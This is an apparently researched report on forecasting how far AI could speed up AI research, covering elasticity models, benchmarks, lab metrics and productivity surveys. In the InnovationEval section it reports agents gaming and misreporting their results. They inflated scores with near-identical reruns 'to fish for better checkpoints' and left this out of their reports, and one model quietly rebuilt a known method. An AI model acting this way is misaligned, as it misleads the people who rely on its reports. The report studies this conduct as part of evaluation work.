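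| Total compute (years of one H100 chip) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed, so they get 50 years of thinking time per calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast, then moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain. Greenblatt's best guess for this second gain is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour would stop helping much at roughly today's level.

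SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. This makes some allowance for duplicated work, because it assumes that the 50-fold increase from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is worth about as much as the 5-fold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

One explanation for an asymmetry is that companies choose their own mix of inputs. A farmer who has balanced land and water would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from 100 times more. A laboratory whose machines stood idle for lack of researchers would hire until both inputs were useful. The equal weights would then describe a balance the company had chosen, and would not apply to the smaller laboratory in the example above, where labour would have 91% of the weight.

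Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference. The compute available for research has grown by over seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and neither labour nor compute has become useless in that time. Companies also can't balance everything, since they can't hire researchers who think 50 times as fast at any salary.

Commenters on the essay also pointed out that today's methods don't suit SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. A company given this ratio overnight would struggle, but one that had always worked this way would have automated its tuning and learned to finish training runs in a day. Only the second company is a fair comparison, because AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of thinking time in which to adapt. The commenter who raised this still expected the second company to be slower than a real laboratory, but had no idea by how much. The thought experiment therefore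 gives a reason to expect some acceleration but no reliable estimate of its size.

Another exchange in the comments returned to near-frontier experiments. Small models may be too weak to reveal anything about methods such as reasoning training, however many experiments a laboratory runs on them. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. Making up for 1,000 times less training compute would take slightly over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. It would take about two and a half months if algorithms improved 20 times as fast, but over two years if they improved only twice as fast.

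### What researchers expected from 900 times the labour

The interview study *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, cited earlier for its overall range of 2 to 20 times, put a similar question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They imagined each employee of their company being replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills and 30 times the speed, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional machines.

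The researchers estimated the effect on a project they had worked on, and then on AI progress as a whole:

| Researcher | Own project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3× for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly far more | 20× for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' worth, about 3× for 10 years' worth |
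| 5 | No estimate | 3× for 3 years' worth, 5–10× for 10 years' worth |

They even disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink. The fourth researcher expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, while the first and fifth expected the speed-up to grow.

Much of the disagreement concerned small experiments. The third researcher thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, while the first thought it would save about 5%. Small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so AI labour could easily increase their number. However, one interviewee warned that training on human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. The researchers also disagreed about how much choosing experiments better would help. One said that choosing them nearly optimally "isn't that much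 better than what competent researchers already do".

Whether these answers favour an elasticity below 1 depends on how much the copies duplicate one another's work. With equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 at 0.83 and 30 at 1, and no interviewee estimated a speed-up in overall progress above 20. But this assumes that 30 copies provide 30 times the labour. If duplication means they provide only 30^0.4, or about 4 times, which is among the harshest penalties economists use, total labour rises 117-fold. An elasticity of 1 then gives a speed-up of 11, well within the range of the interviewees' estimates. Some overall progress also comes from growth in compute, which the copies could not speed up in this scenario, so software progress would have to accelerate by more than the table shows.

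The interviews therefore can't establish the elasticity, but they suggest that people who run these experiments expect limited compute to slow them down but not stop them. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and warn that the five's views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. None of the five had yet worked with the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

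### Tests that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate depends on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, though they expect this to be expensive. Running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

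Most elasticities would be hard to tell apart using the survey. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes research 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.47 times at 2.58. A manager's guess is unlikely to be that precise. The survey could still rule out values near 0, where doubling the researchers would barely speed up research.

Larger changes would be much more informative. With 100 times the labour, the same three elasticities give speed-ups of 2, 10 and 35. A company could never hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it could give two teams the same experiment budget and one of them 100 times as many AI agents as the other. The result would apply only to the kinds of work the agents can do, and a short test might miss ideas that take months to produce results.

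Laboratories already make a version of this choice, because agents and experiments compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI now considers extra AI labour worth some of the compute it could use for experiments. The company didn't publish the share itself, so outsiders can't use it to calculate an elasticity.

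Until better evidence arrives, a forecaster should run the model with several values of the elasticity. A value near 0 is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which even the most cautious researcher expected some acceleration. The 2.58 estimate depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices. Values between 0.5 and 1 fit the remaining evidence better. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour makes research about 2 to 3 times as fast in that range.

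## Testing which parts of research AI can do unaided

Calculations that multiply research labour by ten or a thousand assume that AI systems can do a researcher's whole job. Evaluators test this assumption by giving AI systems research tasks and comparing their results with people's. The tasks range from automatically scored exercises that take a few hours to complete projects in which the AI must find its own idea. Short exercises are cheap enough to repeat many times, so they give fairly precise results, but they cover only a small part of the work. Complete projects are closer to real research, but each one is expensive and somebody has to read the results.

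### From RE-Bench to time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released an influential early benchmark called RE-Bench in late 2024. It contains seven machine learning problems, such as speeding up a kernel or fine-tuning a small language model. Human experts and AI agents worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score their progress. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found easy improvements quickly and then gained little from more time.

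Agents have since become much better at using long time budgets, so a few hours of human work are no longer a demanding baseline. METR (2026) pointed out in July that most benchmarks of AI research have either no human results or only results from 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent that beats an 8-hour attempt might still lose to a researcher who has three months.

METR's best-known measure rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experts on a range of tasks and then ran AI models on them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take people five hours, though it may finish the others in minutes.

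Time-horizon estimates became much less precise once models could do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening at METR, where Cotra works. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then estimated at about 12 hours. That estimate implies a doubling every two months, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings.

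The interval is so wide because the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and a model that succeeds at nearly every task has few failures from which to estimate that length. The estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for these. Timing people on month-long tasks would cost a month's salary per attempt.

These problems affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in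 every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate.

If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and its estimates of recent models' time horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether this happened.

### METR's update of November 2026

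METR published new measurements on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*. The new collection adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

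Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is how developers train them. In coding and mathematics, a program can check a model's answers during training, which makes reinforcement learning effective. A new research direction is much harder to score, and it may take months to find out whether it was a good choice.

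Judgement tasks are also harder to measure, because they take up experts' time and experts disagree. A count of useful designs can also miss progress, since designs could improve steadily for a year before the first one is good enough to use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tasks but thought much more work was needed.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

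Research taste includes the skill of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, which falls between writing code and choosing a research direction. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill separately from coding in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and protecting models against hostile prompts.

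In each trial, a researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code in every trial, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

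Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand. None could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2.

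| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, so it might do better with an equal budget. Separating the researcher from the coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as when the jobs were separate.

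The multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. At the recent rate it would rise 16-fold in a year, compared with 1.8-fold at the earlier rate. But the models' final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring how much compute the models used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be right, because a slightly better researcher can save a lot of compute. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the last 5%. A model whose results are about 5% better throughout would reach the expert's final score in 10 hours instead of 40, which is a compute multiplier of 4.

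For a forecast, the multiplier is the more convenient figure, since doubling it has the same effect as doubling the speed of the machines used for experiments. That doesn't mean a laboratory could manage with half as many machines, because each trial used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, whereas a frontier laboratory runs many at once and learns from them together. The multiplier also measures only how quickly a model reaches the expert's best score, so it doesn't cover results beyond that score.

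### Inventing a method in InnovationEval

Owen and Bye's InnovationEval, the source of the 15% figure given earlier, tests an AI agent on a whole research project. The agent has to invent a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compare the new technique's gain with that of a recent human-written paper the model has never seen. They chose a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

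Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but it made training significantly slower. Sol had apparently copied older methods that it had access to. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that fell outside the task, Sol's result dropped to 15%.

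The agents' reports alone would have given a different impression. Both agents inflated their scores with the near-identical reruns mentioned earlier, and their transcripts show that both recognised that the reruns would do this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A person would have to check everything such an agent produces, and this kind of checking cut the maximum speed-up in the ten-task example from 10 to 5.3.

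Owen and Bye also ran two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not acknowledge doing so. It also searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the paper's score, so the agents had trouble making the method work even when they knew the idea.

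These results date from early October 2026. They don't cover Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, or three models that came out in November: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The test also used only one paper, so it can't show how quickly AI is getting better at this kind of work. Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with more papers, and they think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

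### Why the two results differ

Newer models are only part of the reason why AI did so well on TasteVal and so badly on InnovationEval. Fable 5.1 took part in both. On TasteVal it was probably at least as efficient as the best expert, while on InnovationEval it gave up on a method that it apparently already knew. The tests ask for different things:

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The best score on a set task | A new training technique |
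| Coding | A separate, fixed agent | The agent under test |
| Compute per attempt | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Human comparison | Best expert attempt with the same budget | A published technique |
| Judging the result | Automatic, on hidden data | Partly by people, who examined the methods and reports |

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, uses "strategic taste" for choosing problems and "tactical taste" for choosing experiments. TasteVal measures only tactical taste, while InnovationEval requires some of both, as well as engineering.

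TasteVal also involves little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments found none either. The human experts didn't invent anything in their official solutions either. Of these, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned existing recipes, and 8% changed a known component. Set tasks with a budget of 40 GPU-hours apparently either leave little room for new ideas or don't require them.

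The human baseline is harder to match on InnovationEval because it is a published technique with a clear gain. Most projects by human researchers probably wouldn't match it either, so reaching 15% of the gain doesn't mean the agent was 15% as good as a typical researcher. A fairer test would give several human teams the same question and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, but that would be very expensive.

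Judging one's own results matters much more on InnovationEval. In TasteVal's transcripts, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness does little harm when a scoring program determines the final score, but it can ruin a project in which the researcher decides whether the idea worked.

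If strategic taste lags behind, tests of how well AI chooses ideas should also show a gap, but the right answers are hard to define. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and treats experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these preferences only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An alternative is to compare AI proposals with the work researchers later publish.

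Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison measures resemblance to human research, which isn't quite the same as quality, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

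A forecaster can therefore use TasteVal's multiplier for research in which somebody has already set the goal and the score, but not for choosing the goals. In the ten-task example, choosing the goals was the one task left to a person, and it set the limit on the speed-up.

### Ways these tests mislead

GPT-6 Astra's InnovationEval score shows how quickly a test can lose its value when models can memorise the answers. The SDPO paper was a fair test for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for the models that followed them. To avoid this problem, evaluators can use a finished but unpublished paper and ask its authors to grade the AI's attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn instead wrote new tasks and kept them secret, spending about 30 hours on each. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are any good.

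An agent can appear to have improved a method by reporting only its luckiest run. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. TasteVal reduces this problem by scoring the chosen solution on data the researcher never sees, so luck on the visible data doesn't help. But luck still affects its human standard, which is the best of about three attempts per task, whereas the models' multipliers are averages over six runs. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models.

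All eight TasteVal tasks have a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the clear score, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a related test, in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success for 25 machine learning problems. All five models fell below the target.

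A clear score may affect only the level of AI's results, or it may also affect how fast they grow. The two models lost a similar proportion on the rewritten tasks, which suggests that the multiplier grows about as fast without a clear score. If so, halving the multiplier would set AI back by one doubling, or about three months at the recent rate.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is more pessimistic. It compares time horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so forecasters can't use these ratios as a standard correction. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026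 than expected from the benchmark trend. If that continues, the gap between tests and real work will widen, and adding a fixed delay to a forecast won't correct for it.

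## Measuring how much research work in laboratories is still done by people

AI companies can observe their own staff to measure how much of their research people still do. They have published only a few such figures, mostly about code. Each company counts something different, so two companies with the same level of automation could report very different numbers.

### Candidate measures and what they miss

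| Measure | Sign of a falling human share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at each level of automation | More tasks that AI does alone | How much each task matters |
| Researchers' time | Less time on coding and experiments, more on directing AI | Thinking away from the screen, and the quality of the results |
| Code changes that need a person | A smaller share | All work other than code, and the difference between a quick glance and a week's work |
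| Spending on staff and on compute | A larger share for compute | Whether the compute replaced anyone or went into a bigger training run |
| Speed-up reported by staff | A higher number | Errors in people's judgement of their own work |

Most of these appear among the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. To measure researchers' time, for example, they suggest software that uses AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as debugging or reviewing AI output. A drop in one category wouldn't necessarily mean that people were doing less work. Suppose a researcher used to write code for 20 hours a week, and now writes it for 4 hours and spends 16 hours checking code from AI agents. The time spent writing has fallen by 80%, but the hours of human work on code haven't changed.

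Headcount is just as ambiguous. A laboratory might need fewer researchers once AI does much of the work, or it might hire more because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck. Companies could also list the actions that AI may take without human approval, but such a list would not show whether people read what they approve.

Chan and colleagues also warn that the metrics may change little even when the pace of research changes a lot, as would happen if AI took over the last human task in the ten-task example.

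### Figures from inside the companies

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google DeepMind measured how often people were still involved. AI wrote most of its production code too, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

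These figures are compatible. If an engineer describes a change in two sentences and an agent writes all 500 lines, AI wrote 100% of the code, but the change still needed a person. Google DeepMind's measure is closer to what a forecaster needs, though it doesn't distinguish between writing those two sentences and doing a month of design work.

Hours of work are also hard to compare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's figure for the same month, mentioned earlier, was about three to one, but it covers OpenAI's research organisation, while Anthropic's covers the whole company. An hour of agent time can also be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's, and one person can start ten agents and use the work of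 only one.

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what the agents can contribute. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that most delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

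Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes as employees give Claude harder work.

To measure research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Using these two results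 to estimate the share of the work still done by people would require knowing how often researchers take such detours.

Outsiders can study some of OpenAI's engineering because the code for its coding agent, Codex, is public. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. Contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates on a small but growing fraction of the days they worked. The estimates measure the effort needed to write the code, which may differ from the code's value. Codex is also a product rather than a research project.

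### Why self-reports err

Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask people, but their answers vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail put the uplift closer to 1.5.

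METR (2026) surveyed a wider range of engineers and researchers. At the median, they thought AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that these would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to them for that long, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

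Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. Respondents still had to imagine how those projects would have gone without AI, which becomes harder the longer they have used it. Chan and colleagues point out that people may also forget to count a task once AI does all of it, which would make the reported uplift too low.

Estimates of uplift also depend on the choice of average. The LessWrong user wunan notes that in another Anthropic survey, of employees who used AI heavily, the median uplift was 2 but the mean was over 3. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If those answers are accurate, the mean better reflects a company's total output, but they are also the most likely to be exaggerated.

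METR's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group in its survey. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### METR's trials with software developers

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.4.

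Dividing Anthropic's median of 4 by that factor would give 2.8, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same. The developers in the trial used tools from early 2025, and some had little experience with them. Anthropic's staff have far more practice and much better models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February:

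| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new results is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

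Holding back such tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

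### The dispute over Anthropic's February 2026 survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also used a staff survey, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to automate research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

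METR's main objection in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was to the survey's answer options. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or all thought it was 1%.

Five employees initially gave a higher probability than this. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's capabilities after reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". The survey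 also told employees that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and introduced the key question as one about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had found no such capability, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR added that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance".

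METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models Anthropic had by mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From eight times the code to less than three times the research

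Counting code avoids the problems of self-reports, but research output doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code. Anthropic reported that code merged per person per day rose eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), first author of METR's time-horizon paper, tried to estimate the actual gain.

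Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that a line of code is as useful as before. The simplest version of the calculation uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, this time to combine code with all other research work. If code output rises by a factor of *M*, and coding used to take up a share *β* of researchers' time, the labour uplift is

*U* = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

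Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 2x, since half the work is no faster than before. Kwa's figure is higher because, in the formula, extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher could test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

Kwa then varied how easily code replaces other work. This is another elasticity of substitution, separate from the one between labour and compute. If *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding and *σ* is the elasticity, then

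*U* = (*β* · *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

Setting *M* to 8 gives the following results:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.1× |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. The effects cancel best when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so the near-cancellation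 at a factor of 8 is partly luck.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausible. At 0, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible, because even if coding were instant, they could do only twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code.

The estimated uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on the elasticity. Kwa chose 50% for this share because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. With the simple formula, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3. Better records of researchers' time would therefore improve the estimate more than further work on the elasticity.

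AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for other code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, then in this model AI makes unimportant code 23 times as fast to write and important code 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to 2.5. Other plausible splits of coding time give an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

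### Objections to Kwa's estimate

AI code may be longer than human code that does the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusted by a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's code output would have risen only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code would give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. At the end of 2025, AI probably already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then more than tripled in six months, even though newer models don't seem to be much wordier than earlier ones.

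Much of the new code may also be of little use. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. The formula accounts for some of this, because extra code becomes less valuable as its quantity grows. But it assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, and they may instead write code because it has become fun. Anthropic also builds products, and code that improves a product may do nothing for research.

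Kwa thinks any one of these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Several moderate effects together could also bring it below 2. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, useful output has risen by a factor of 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's figure.

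Kwa's calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the labour uplift in the simple version would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall progress speeds up by less than the labour uplift, because progress also depends on compute.

### Whether any of these series can be extrapolated

| Series | Published values | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person at Anthropic (2021–2024 = 1) | 2.5, 5.8 and 8 in three successive quarters to mid-2026 | Uneven growth, and uncertain value per line |
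| Code written by Claude at Anthropic | A few per cent in early 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Cannot rise above 100% |
| Claude's success on open-ended tasks | About 26%, then 76% six months later | Short, with a changing mix of tasks |
| Value of work with AI in METR's survey | 1.3× in March 2025, 2× in March 2026 | People gave the 2025 figure from memory |
| Time needed with AI in METR's trials | 19% more, then 18% less for returning developers | Developers avoid working without AI |
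| Google DeepMind's code changes needing a person | 88% in October 2026 | Only one value |

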